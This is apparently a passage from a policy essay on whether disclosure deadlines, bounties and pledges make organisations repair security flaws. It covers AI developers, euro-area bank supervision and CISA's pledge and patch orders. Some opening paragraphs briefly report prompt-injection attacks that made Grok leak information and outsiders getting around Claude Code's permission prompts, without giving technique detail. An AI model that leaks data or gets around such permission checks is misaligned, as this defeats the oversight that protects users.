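xAI declined to treat one set of prompt injection reports as vulnerabilities. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who had reported ways to manipulate the company's chatbot, Grok, and make it leak information. The researcher answered xAI's questions over several weeks. xAI then closed every report as "Informational", a grade that earns no reward under its published scale, and the researcher made the findings public in December 2024.

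xAI may have thought that these were unavoidable limits of a language model. But if an attack could leak another user's data, Microsoft's scale would make it important or critical, with a reward of up to $30,000 in Copilot. xAI may also have changed Grok later without reopening the reports. The researcher, however, had no repair date to wait for and concluded that publication was necessary to raise awareness.

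Anthropic has acknowledged a problem that takes longer to repair. Its Claude Code agent writes and runs software on a user's computer and asks for permission before running certain commands. By 7 May 2026, outsiders had found ways around this step, and Anthropic told researchers it was working on a fix for the whole group of flaws. In the meantime, it would probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates if the planned fix would cover them.

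One thorough repair may well be better than a series of small patches, but Anthropic's notice gave no completion date, and the arrangement gives researchers less reason to keep studying a weakness while it is unfixed. Microsoft has a similar rule and typically pays nothing for a report about a type of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix for that type. Both companies would put more pressure on themselves if they published when they started such a project and when they aimed to finish it.

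### Do reports lead to repairs?

Outside reports probably do lead developers to fix ordinary bugs sooner than they otherwise would. Meta's privacy flaw was still there when Hodkasia reported it, and the company fixed it within about a month. It is hard to see why Meta would have fixed it then without his report. This is better evidence of an effect than a published policy is, but a single success that both the researcher and the company were happy to discuss may not be typical.

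Google said it received over 140 reports in the first year of rewards for flaws in its generative AI products, and that about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem. It said the rate was similar across its reward programmes as a whole. Some of the other reports may have been wrong, duplicated or out of scope, so the rate doesn't show what share of real flaws Google acted on. It also doesn't show how long the changes took or how well they worked.

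Most other published figures are for payments. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Meta paid about $2 million in the first months of 2026, across all its products. Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million in a year and said that researchers had helped it identify and resolve more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, also across all products. Payments show that a company took reports seriously, but it can still leave the flaws open for months.

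Suppose two developers each announce that they fixed 50 reported flaws last year. The first received 60 valid reports and usually fixed the flaws within two weeks, while the second received 500 and usually took six months. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how many reports each company received, how many it accepted, why it rejected the others, and when it received each report and fixed the flaw. They would also need to know how many accepted flaws were still open, because an average repair time based only on fixed flaws leaves out the slowest cases.

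For prompt injection and jailbreaks, a repair date doesn't show that the flaw is fixed, because a developer can block the exact wording in a report and leave the model just as vulnerable to slightly different wording. An independent tester should measure how often attacks succeed before and after the change, using attacks the developer didn't see when it built the defence. The tester should repeat the measurement when the developer updates the model, since an old problem can return.

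Developers could publish much of this without helping attackers. Anthropic already keeps a public ledger of flaws it finds in other people's software. While the details of a flaw are still secret, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. Once it releases the record, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the record hasn't been altered. Developers could keep a similar ledger for their own products, with the dates of each report and repair. They could still try to leave out embarrassing cases, but the researcher who sent in a report would know if it was missing.

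## What did banks do when supervisors set deadlines without fines?

Euro-area banks wrote plans when their supervisor set a deadline, but there is little evidence yet that the deadline made them fix weaknesses faster. In July 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the area's largest banks, gave them until 31 October to explain how they would defend themselves against attackers who use AI. It was still reviewing the plans on 1 December. Many older weaknesses have persisted even though supervisors asked banks to fix them. Still, supervisors can inspect a bank that ignores such a deadline, make it hold more capital and take formal action against it. No authority has the same combination of powers over AI developers.

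### What did the ECB ask for?

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, made the request in a letter of 7 July. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she warned the banks' chief executives that AI models can find software flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed, leaving defenders less time. The letter went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026).

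Each bank had to set out concrete measures, provide staff and money for them, make clear who was responsible, and set completion dates. Buch listed six areas for the plans to cover. The last column of the table gives possible ways for a supervisor to check whether a bank had carried out its plan.

| Area | Example from the letter | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all technology in use, including open-source parts, and connect less of it to the internet | Scan from outside for systems missing from the list |
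| Patching | Prepare to install more patches, more often | Measure the time from a patch's release to its installation |
| Monitoring | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of an intruder | Stage an attack and see whether staff notice |
| Management and suppliers | Make sure budgets and staffing are sufficient; find out how prepared suppliers are to patch quickly | Count unfilled posts; read the repair times in contracts |
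| Layered defences and old technology | Divide networks into separate parts; replace unsupported systems | Count the unsupported systems still running |
| Recovery | Practise for attacks through unknown flaws and for failures at cloud providers | Time how long the bank takes to restore its data from backups |

Buch offered the examples "for consideration" and did not say how many days a bank could take to install an urgent patch. The ECB set a firm deadline for a document, but the banks chose most of the dates in it for finishing the work, much as Anthropic set the goals in its own roadmap. A bank that promised in October to replace an old payment system by 2029 would have met the ECB's deadline while still running the old system. Unlike Anthropic, though, the bank has a supervisor that can tell it 2029 is too late.

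Buch was stricter about weaknesses that supervisors had already found. She told banks to deal "without delay" with open findings on technology and security, including those from inspections and a 2024 test of how well banks could withstand a cyberattack.

In return, the ECB gave the banks some relief. It postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changing inspections and other reviews case by case. It might also adjust work on earlier recommendations, especially in areas outside the plan that need much of the same specialists' time. This is sensible if the specialists are scarce, but a bank could then patch its internet-facing systems sooner by postponing another repair, much as some software makers put Project Zero's reports ahead of others.

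Each bank has an assigned team of supervisors, which Buch said would discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB would also compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. Comparing plans helps supervisors judge excuses. If a bank says it can't install an urgent patch in less than 60 days, its team may find that hard to dispute unless, say, 80 similar banks plan to do it within a week. Outsiders can't make this comparison for AI developers because the developers publish too little about their security.

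### Why did London and Washington set no deadline?

The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve took a softer approach than the ECB on the day Buch sent her letter. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said his approach was "not about issuing edicts", CNA reported. He wanted banks and officials to meet and share what they knew about vulnerabilities. The Bank of England had long told British banks to strengthen their defences but had not set public deadlines.

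Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI. Her speech was mainly about helping banks adopt AI, whereas Buch was writing about attackers who use it, so their statements are weak evidence of how differently the Federal Reserve and the ECB would treat a bank that was slow to patch.

Bailey's approach has an advantage when nobody yet knows the best defence. A bank that has just found a serious weakness may speak more freely in a meeting than in a plan that its supervisor will later use to judge it. But meetings also make it easier for a bank to agree with everyone and then do little. The ECB partly combined the two approaches. It had met banks in the spring to hear their views, and it intended to share what it learned from their plans.

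### What has happened since October?

The ECB told euro-area finance ministers on 9 November that it was assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry (*Written overview for the exchange of views*, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *مسؤولة في «المركزي الأوروبي» تحذِّر من تصاعد الهجمات السيبرانية على بنوك المنطقة* reports that Buch gave a similar account to the European Parliament on 1 December. There seems to be no public count yet of the banks that submitted on time, the plans the ECB found inadequate, or the promised measures that are complete.

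The deadline probably caused banks to produce these documents. A bank might have improved its patching anyway, because Mythos and similar models had made the danger obvious, but it would have had little reason to write a plan with these contents for its supervisor by the end of October. Writing a plan could also lead to repairs if the board then had to approve money or the bank discovered a system that nobody was maintaining. The public would not be able to see either effect by early December.

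The number of attacks won't show whether the plans worked, because it depends more on the attackers than on the banks' defences. Buch told Parliament that attacks on euro-area banks had increased considerably over the past year. Malicious actions caused a relatively small share of the major cyber incidents at those banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and most of these incidents had little impact, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026), which reported on an ECB review. Attacks can increase and still cause only a small share of major incidents if most of them fail.

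Counting only the serious attacks that succeed has a different problem, which is that they are rare. Suppose two succeed across the 110 banks in an average year, and the plans cut this to one. If attacks succeed independently of each other, the chance of a year with none would be about 14% without the plans and 37% with them. A 2027 with no successful serious attacks would therefore be only weak evidence that the plans had worked. The time banks take to install patches would be a better early measure, and supervisors could collect it from every bank.

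### What does the 92% figure measure?

On 19 November the ECB published the results of its annual review of 108 banks. The review found deficiencies in cybersecurity, supplier management and technology controls at 92% of them (Bentzien, 2026, in *EZB*).

The figure is the share of banks where supervisors found such weaknesses, so it doesn't show how many weaknesses each bank had or how dangerous they were. A bank with an incomplete list of its suppliers and a bank that attackers could easily shut down might both be among the 92%. The figure could also stay the same for years while banks improved, if supervisors kept finding new problems as old ones were fixed.

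The figure is better understood as a description of the problem that the October plans were meant to solve than as a measure of whether they worked. The ECB published it less than three weeks after the plans were due, which was too soon for banks to have replaced old systems or hired many staff.

Supervisory scores are a better indication of severity, and nearly three-quarters of the banks received poor ones, according to Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. These were presumably scores for technology or operational risk, which Bentzien lists among the categories where banks did worst. The average overall score did not change from the year before, and 86% of banks kept their previous score.

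The ECB's response to weaknesses in general was more selective. It imposed new qualitative measures (instructions to correct a weakness rather than demands for more capital) on 78 banks, and only 12% of those measures concerned operational risk, which includes technology failures. If about 99 banks had technology weaknesses, then at least 20 or so of them received no new measure of any kind, though some may still have been working on instructions from earlier years.

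The number of new measures fell by about half from 2025. The ECB had changed its review to concentrate on the most severe risks, which allowed it to issue fewer measures, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026), so the drop doesn't mean that banks had half as many problems. A supervisor that sends banks fewer instructions may get faster action on the most important ones. It may also leave smaller weaknesses open for longer, and an attacker can sometimes combine several of them to do serious damage.

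### Have banks corrected older weaknesses?

The July letter is evidence that supervisory findings can stay open for a long time, since Buch would not have needed to mention findings from the 2024 test if every bank had closed them. She didn't say how many remained open, so they could be a small minority.

BaFin, Germany's national financial supervisor, also said that its examinations still showed considerable weaknesses in many institutions' technology, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). Some financial firms use decades-old computers and programs. Replacing one can take years and may interrupt payments if it goes wrong, so a bank can take a finding seriously and still not have fixed the problem long after the deadline.

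Banks have also been slow to improve their risk data, the figures they use to add up how much they could lose across all their businesses. In the 2026 review, the ECB again told them to improve how they combine and report these figures. Bentzien reports that poor data, weaknesses in the design of computer systems and too much manual work were still holding banks back. Progress was slow even though banks also need this information to manage their own money safely, which gave them a reason to improve beyond the supervisor's requests.

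Supervisors also point to successes. Frank Elderson, the Supervisory Board's vice-chair, told the European Parliament that banks had reduced their Russian business faster after supervisors pressed them following the invasion of Ukraine (Elderson, 2026, *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*). He also credited supervisors with getting banks to address risks from rising interest rates before the banking turmoil of March 2023, and said banks had made "notable progress" on climate risk.

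These examples are weaker evidence of an added effect than they first appear. War and sanctions had made business in Russia dangerous and embarrassing, so banks would have reduced it anyway, though perhaps more slowly. Elderson was also describing the results of his own institution's work. But supervisors might plausibly have more success with Russian loans than with old computers, because a bank can sell a loan or let it expire, and the supervisor can see the remaining amount on the balance sheet. It is much harder to measure how safe a computer system is, and harder still to replace one by a certain date.

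A distant deadline seems to have achieved little so far. International regulators gave the financial sector until 2035 to finish adopting encryption that can withstand future quantum computers, which may be able to break some of today's codes. But only 8% of the 85 EU banks surveyed by the European Banking Authority had a roadmap for the change, according to BNT's *ЕЦБ призовава банките да ускорят мерките за киберсигурност*.

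Banks had some reason to wait. BNT cites an estimate that the change could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion if they rush it, compared with about $12 billion if they make it gradually. But a bank can write a roadmap long before it replaces any software, and having one makes a gradual change possible. In December the ECB was preparing a letter asking the largest banks to move faster and report on their progress. The 2035 date alone was evidently not enough to get most of the surveyed banks to plan, which is a good argument for adding earlier dates for the first steps.

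### How could researchers isolate the effect of a deadline?

British banks faced the same new AI models without the ECB's deadline, but comparing them with euro-area banks would not isolate the deadline's effect. Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos in July, and access to such a model could affect how many flaws a bank finds and how quickly it repairs them. British banks were also under some pressure, because British authorities had issued their own statement on AI and cyber resilience in May.

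Smaller banks in the euro area may be a better comparison. The letter went only to banks that the ECB supervises directly, while national authorities supervise most of the others. Researchers could compare banks just above and just below the cutoff for direct ECB supervision, since they are likely to use similar software and face similar attackers.

Suppose the banks that received the letter cut their average time to install an urgent patch from 20 days to 12, while slightly smaller banks that received no letter cut theirs from 22 to 18. If the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same number of days, the letter caused 4 of the first group's 8 days of improvement. Looking only at the first group would credit the letter with all 8.

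This comparison may soon become impossible. A&O Shearman expects BaFin and other national authorities to make similar demands of the banks they supervise (*ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Smaller banks that expect the same letter may start work early, which would make the ECB's deadline look less effective than it was. The larger banks may also have started before July, because the ECB had already discussed the threat with them in the spring. Researchers would therefore need patching records from before those meetings.

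A better test would be for the ECB to ask a randomly chosen half of the banks for detailed progress reports every three months and the other half every six, then compare how quickly each group resolved its supervisory findings. Every bank would still have to protect itself, and the ECB would learn whether more frequent reporting was worth the extra paperwork.

### What gives a deadline force without a fine?

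According to InfoCom, the ECB planned no sanctions for failing to comply with the letter, but it could use the plans to compare banks and intervene where it found gaps. Becker (2026), in *EZB*, reported that the ECB promises to follow up promptly on severe and persistent deficiencies and to take enforcement measures if a bank doesn't correct them.

The letter also builds on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which already requires financial firms to manage technology risk, test their systems, prepare for incidents and control risks from their suppliers. A bank that wrote an excellent plan but left dangerous systems unpatched could therefore be breaking DORA, whatever the status of the letter. The law firm A&O Shearman told banks to treat the letter as an immediate priority and open findings as particularly urgent. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has a reason to stress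 urgency, but its clients are also likely to act on that advice.

Supervisors can check whether plans are accurate, so a bank that exaggerated in October risks being contradicted by an inspector. Europa Press reports that for 2027 to 2029 the ECB plans on-site inspections of cybersecurity and outside suppliers, as well as penetration tests under DORA, in which authorised testers try to break into a bank's systems.

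Supervisors can make a weakness expensive without a fine by requiring a risky bank to have more capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs its losses. In its 2025 review, the ECB added an average of 0.16 percentage points to the capital requirements of six banks because of their lending to heavily indebted companies (ECB, 2025). For a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets (loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are), this means €160 million more capital.

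The bank keeps the €160 million, so its yearly cost is much smaller. If capital costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the requirement costs it €8 million a year. The bank pays this every year until the supervisor removes the requirement, so it saves money by fixing the problem sooner. A single fine gives the bank no such reason to hurry once it has paid. The pressure is weaker for banks that already hold more capital than they need, as many in the euro area do. The 2025 example also concerned lending, not cybersecurity.

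The table compares these powers with what an AI developer in the United States faces.

| Source of pressure | Large euro-area bank | US developer of frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | The bank needs a licence, which the ECB can withdraw | No general licence to train or release a model |
| Regular contact with officials | A team of supervisors follows the bank from year to year | Voluntary reviews of particular models |
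| Inspection of security | On-site inspections and penetration tests | Mostly outside reviews that the developer agrees to |
| Cost of leaving a weakness open | Closer supervision and possibly higher capital requirements | No equivalent requirement |
| Security rules | DORA | Some state rules, such as California's, and EU rules for the most capable models |

These differences make it risky to apply evidence from banks to AI developers. A bank knows that the team reading its plan will return next year and can look at its systems. Even if banks respond well to the ECB's October deadline, a government that only announces a date can't expect the same response from a developer. If banks respond poorly despite this supervision, a deadline without it is even less likely to work.

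Banks also have more money for repairs than many of the volunteer software projects that struggled with Anthropic's reports. Buch told the European Parliament on 2 July that high profits gave banks room to invest, and their annual return on equity reached almost 11% in the second quarter of 2026. Leading AI developers also have resources for repairs, as Anthropic showed when it moved product engineers to security work, but they have no supervisor who can insist on such a move.

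### Can banks put pressure on their suppliers?

A bank can't install a patch that its software supplier hasn't written. About a fifth of the cyber incidents in the ECB's review came from third-party suppliers, and a deadline for the bank does little about these unless the bank can influence the supplier. Clancy (2026) reports in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities also faced calls to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

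Buch suggested that banks' agreements with suppliers should allow for rapid repairs, and reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for services they outsource. A large bank may be able to negotiate a repair time with a small software company, but it has much less power over a dominant cloud provider, which can lose one customer more easily than the bank can move all its systems.

DORA partly addresses this by giving authorities oversight of the technology providers that the financial sector depends on most. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets (the ESAs) had already asked these providers how they were dealing with threats from advanced AI. The ESAs expect to cover this in their 2027 examinations of the providers, according to their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026).

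Similar pressure could reach AI developers through their sales to banks. More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI. Many of them could ask an AI supplier how quickly it fixes reported flaws. But a bank mainly wants to protect its own data and keep its services running, so it has much less reason to ask how well the supplier protects its model weights.

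The US government used more direct power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About three weeks later it let the company restore access for selected foreign users, and Anthropic agreed to keep looking for security risks and fixing them, Reuters reported. The government could make Anthropic comply because it controlled access to a market, much as a bank supervisor controls a licence. But officials worried that foreign intelligence services might misuse the models, and a developer can reduce that risk without better protecting its weights. The order also came only after researchers had got around a model's safeguards, whereas a bank supervisor can demand a repair before anything goes wrong and return to check it.

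## What have pledges and deadlines without fines achieved in other sectors?

In the United States, patch deadlines for government agencies seem to have worked better than a voluntary pledge for software companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs both, and neither carries a fine. Hundreds of companies have signed the pledge to make their products safer, but in June 2025 CISA listed progress reports from only ten of them. Since 2021, CISA has required federal agencies to fix certain flaws by set dates. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that these agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix the flaws by the deadline.

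### What did the software companies promise?

A product is "secure by design" if its maker builds security in from the start, so that customers don't have to add it later. Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, makers of business software promise a "good-faith effort" towards seven goals within a year of signing. The last column of the table shows how much an outsider could check without the company's help.

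| Goal | Example of progress | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| More use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Require it by default | Partly: customers see the login rule, but not how many people use it |
| Fewer default passwords shared by every copy of a product | Give each copy its own random password | Yes, but only one product at a time |
| Fewer vulnerabilities of a whole class | Write new products in a language that prevents memory errors | Hardly, without access to the code |
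| More customers installing patches | Turn on automatic updates | Partly: the setting is visible, but the number of customers who keep it on is not |
| A vulnerability disclosure policy | Allow public testing and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith | Yes |
| Better public records of vulnerabilities | State the type of weakness behind each flaw | Yes, for the flaws that the company publishes |
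| Evidence of intrusions | Give customers activity logs at no extra charge | Yes, if the outsider is a customer |

The pledge is more specific than the 2023 White House commitments, because it sets a deadline and CISA gives examples of progress for most of the goals. But companies still decide how to demonstrate progress, can start with a few products, and choose which class of vulnerability to reduce.

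Under the CISA pledge, a company that makes measurable progress should publish an account of it within the year. If a company makes no measurable progress, CISA only encourages it to explain what it tried and what got in the way. A company could therefore achieve little, publish nothing and still say it had made an effort. CISA says it does not enforce the pledge or verify what companies do.

### How many companies reported progress?

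The first 68 companies signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge on 8 May 2024, and the total had reached 248 about six months later, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 in November 2024.

Reports came much more slowly. In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* covered ten companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Beyond Identity, Chainguard, Cloud Software Group, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft, Rubrik, Snowflake and Versasec. The year had ended for the original 68 signatories, and at most ten of them (15%) had reports listed. Many of the later signatories, who brought the total to 267, may still have had time left.

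CISA's list is also incomplete. It omits Okta and Sophos, which had both described their progress to The Record in 2024. It also omits Google, although Jack Cable, the CISA adviser who helped lead the project, had praised its work on secure code. After six months, Cable said he had seen "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports, some of which may have come from the same company. By any of these counts, CISA had far more signatures than published results.

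### Which changes came from the pledge?

Five large signatories told reporters what they had done in the first six months. The table is based on their statements in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*.

| Company | What it reported | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Required administrators to use multi-factor authentication from July 2024; nearly 700,000 customers enrolled for the first time | The count starts in April, before the pledge, and AWS said it was already "well aligned" when it signed |
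| Fortinet | Turned on automatic updates for entry-level devices | It said that more customers now install patches, but gave no figure |
| Microsoft | Required multi-factor authentication for several cloud services from October 2024; began publishing records of critical cloud flaws | It was already running a broad security programme of its own |
| Okta | Completed three goals; aimed for all customers' administrators to use multi-factor authentication | The rate was still 91%, and a target is not a result |
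| Sophos | Met the "core requirements" of all seven goals | It had made multi-factor authentication compulsory before the pledge |

The best-supported claims are about changes that customers can see. When Microsoft requires a second proof of identity, customers see the requirement at login, so they would soon notice if the claim were false. AWS's figure of 700,000 is harder to interpret because AWS didn't give its total number of customers, so outsiders can't calculate what share enrolled. Some of those who enrolled would also have done so without the pledge.

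The best hint that the pledge changed what companies did comes from Okta. Its security chief, David Bradbury, said that while making the commitment, the company found exceptions to its default settings, which it now intended to close. This suggests that the pledge made Okta look for gaps it had not been planning to fix, although the only evidence is the company's own account.

Fortinet, by contrast, had eliminated default passwords, published a disclosure policy and added the type of weakness to its vulnerability records before it signed. CISA invites companies to describe goals they already meet. This helps customers choose a product, but it can also make progress reports overstate the pledge's effect.

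The pledge may have helped companies learn from each other, which requires no pressure. CISA held monthly meetings where a few signatories described their work to about 150 people, under a rule that kept their remarks anonymous. An engineer who hears how a competitor moved its customers to multi-factor authentication can copy the method. Cable said companies found the meetings valuable, though he was one of the organisers.

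### Why did CISA keep companies that fell behind?

Cable said CISA would not necessarily remove the name of a company that made no progress, because the public should be able to see whether it had kept its promise. He expected a planned web page of progress reports to show which companies had published nothing after a year.

This is a good argument for keeping the names, but CISA's page lists only the companies that have reported, so it puts little pressure on the others. To find those, a customer has to compare the page with the list of signatories and then look up when each company signed. Meanwhile, a company that does nothing can keep telling customers that it has taken the pledge. CISA could easily have fixed this with one table showing every signatory, when its report was due and whether the report had appeared.

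CISA also planned to have a civil-society organisation assess the companies' progress. Cable said the main aim was an independent view, since CISA did not want to be both organiser and judge. But the companies themselves wrote the reports that CISA listed in June 2025.

Customers could apply some of the pressure that pledges without fines lack. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* advises them to ask a software maker which classes of vulnerability it has targeted and what figures show a reduction. As with banks and their suppliers, this works best for large customers, and most customers can't check the figures.

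### Did software become safer?

CISA published a review of vulnerabilities in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the flaws on CISA's list of those attackers have used came from "stubborn weaknesses", types of error that have been among the top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under criteria from 2007. The article concludes that voluntary pledges have underdelivered.

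That conclusion may be right, but the 41.5% figure is weak evidence for it. The list includes flaws in software that companies wrote long before the pledge, and the figure does not separate signatories from other companies. Also, preventing memory errors can mean rewriting a large product in another programming language, which takes years.

For a fairer test, researchers could count the exploited flaws in each signatory's new products before and after it signed, then count them over the same period for similar companies that did not sign. Exploited flaws would be a better measure than all reported flaws, because CISA expects reports to rise at first when a company starts looking harder for flaws. Even this test would somewhat overstate the pledge's effect if the signatories were already more interested in security.

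### Patch deadlines for federal agencies

CISA has more control over federal agencies. In November 2021 it issued an order, BOD 22-01, that created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw to this public list if the flaw has an official identifier, attackers are trying to use it, and a remedy is available. It also sets a date by which agencies must act. Edwards found that most flaws added since early 2022 had a three-week deadline, though a few had one week or six months.

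Project Zero's deadlines press a vendor to write a patch, and CISA's then require agencies to install it. CISA's list is also fairly short. It grew by about 17 flaws a month in 2023, while tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities are found each year.

Agencies had to report whether they had fixed the listed flaws, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Fining an agency would make less sense than fining a company, because the money would mostly move from one part of the government to another.

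### How much better did agencies do?

Edwards's firm, Bitsight, scans systems from the internet, so he could compare agencies with other organisations without relying on what they reported. Using data on more than a million organisations, he found that on average they fixed 40% of the listed flaws by CISA's date. If organisations outside the order fixed about the same share, "63% more likely" means agencies fixed about 65%. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* gives 56% for the same comparison, which would mean agencies fixed about 62%. In either case, agencies would have missed more than a third of their deadlines.

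The comparison measures whether flaws were fixed on time, not how quickly. With a three-week deadline, an agency that fixes a flaw on day 20 is on time and a company that fixes it on day 22 is late, but their systems were exposed for almost the same period. The difference in the average time to fix a flaw could therefore be much smaller or larger than 63%.

We also can't credit the order with the whole difference, because agencies may have more security staff than a typical small business, and many organisations outside the order may never have looked at the dates. Bitsight could see only about 20% of the listed flaws, nearly all of them in systems that face the internet, so it might not have noticed if an agency patched its public website promptly but neglected its employees' laptops.

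Across all organisations, half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But attackers are using the listed flaws, which gives organisations a good reason to fix them quickly even if they ignore the deadline. According to Help Net Security, technology companies fixed listed flaws fastest, at 93 days, although the order did not apply to them because they are private companies.

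Researchers could learn more from the timing of repairs. If agencies respond to CISA's date, their repairs should bunch shortly before it, much as software makers released many patches during Project Zero's grace period. Other organisations' repairs of the same flaws should show less bunching. Simply comparing flaws with one-week and three-week deadlines would be misleading, because criminals were nearly twice as likely to have used the one-week flaws in ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's data and demand payment. Agencies might have fixed those flaws sooner because they feared such attacks, even without a shorter deadline.

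### More flaws and shorter deadlines in 2026

Organisations in general are now falling further behind. They fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) adds that the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, and that the share of listed flaws left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. These figures are not specific to federal agencies, so they don't show whether the agencies kept their lead.

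Security teams don't seem to have slowed down on the repairs they completed. Sistany cites data from the security firm Qualys in which the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. Over the same period, detections of listed flaws on organisations' systems rose by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million.

Teams can fix more cases and still fall further behind. As a rough calculation, if Verizon's percentages applied to Qualys's counts, organisations would have fixed about 112 million cases in the earlier year and 137 million in the later one, while the number left unfixed would have risen from 183 million to 390 million. Overloaded open-source projects have the same problem on a smaller scale.

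CISA responded by asking agencies to be more selective. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new order, BOD 26-04, which replaced BOD 22-01 and an older order on systems that face the internet. The deadline now depends on four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether an attacker could fully automate the attack
- how much control the attacker would gain

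Agencies get three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. According to CyberScoop and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, the three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet all four criteria, but Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says three are enough.

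In return, agencies can postpone much of their other work. At one agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of the flaws needed fixing within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The ECB made a similar trade with the banks. The risk is that an attacker exploits a flaw that the agency has put off fixing.

Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new timelines, so it is too early to know whether they can meet the three-day deadline. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage that. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could do so today.

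CISA had already set at least one even shorter deadline. On Tuesday 27 October, it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were using (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). An agency that patched on Thursday would have met the deadline but could still have had an intruder who broke in on Monday, because a patch generally doesn't remove someone already inside. For the most dangerous flaws, the new order therefore also requires agencies to check whether anyone got in before the patch.

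The shorter deadlines will make it harder to compare agencies' performance before and after the change. Suppose an agency used to fix its most dangerous flaws in 15 days and now takes 5. It is three times as fast, but it used to meet a three-week deadline and now misses a three-day one. CISA should publish the number of days agencies take as well as the share of deadlines they meet.

The new rules will also reach some private companies through government contracts. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, announced that adopting matching rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities would be "mandatory" by 7 December (FedRAMP, 2026). Even without a fine, a cloud company that wants government customers has a reason to comply, and so would an AI developer that sells to agencies through FedRAMP.

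### Why might the deadlines work better than the pledge?

CISA can monitor agencies much more closely than it can monitor software companies. Under the new order, agencies must report the status of their flaws automatically through a shared dashboard. They must also let CISA scan their systems from outside and confirm every three months which internet addresses belong to them. CISA reports each year to senior officials, including the head of the White House budget office, so an agency that ignores a deadline may have to explain itself to people who influence its funding.

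Sistany argues that a regulator can influence a decision only as far as it can see the information the decision is based on. The contrast between the two programmes fits this argument but doesn't prove it. The agencies' deadlines are also legally binding, and CISA asks agencies for something much narrower, usually to install a particular patch by a particular day. Any of these differences could explain why agencies did better than other organisations. Nobody has measured the pledge's effect in the same way, so it may have achieved more than the few published reports suggest.

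Researchers could use the pledge to test whether visibility matters. Cable said that CISA could measure companies' vulnerability records and disclosure policies directly, but would have to rely on companies' own reports about default passwords and classes of vulnerability. If companies respond to being watched, signatories should have improved more on the goals CISA could measure directly than on the others, relative to companies that did not sign. Researchers would have to account for how hard each goal is, because publishing a policy is far easier than rewriting a product.

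An AI developer could adopt the stronger arrangement without waiting for a law, by promising to meet the federal deadlines on every system that stores or can reach its model weights and letting an outside auditor see the repair dates. The KEV catalogue is public, and CISA encourages organisations outside the government to follow the new order's approach. Keeping this promise would not stop a dishonest employee or an attacker with an unknown flaw. But the promise would be much more precise than one to maintain an "appropriately secure environment", and the auditor could tell within weeks whether the developer was keeping it.

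## Does public pressure change what AI developers do about security?

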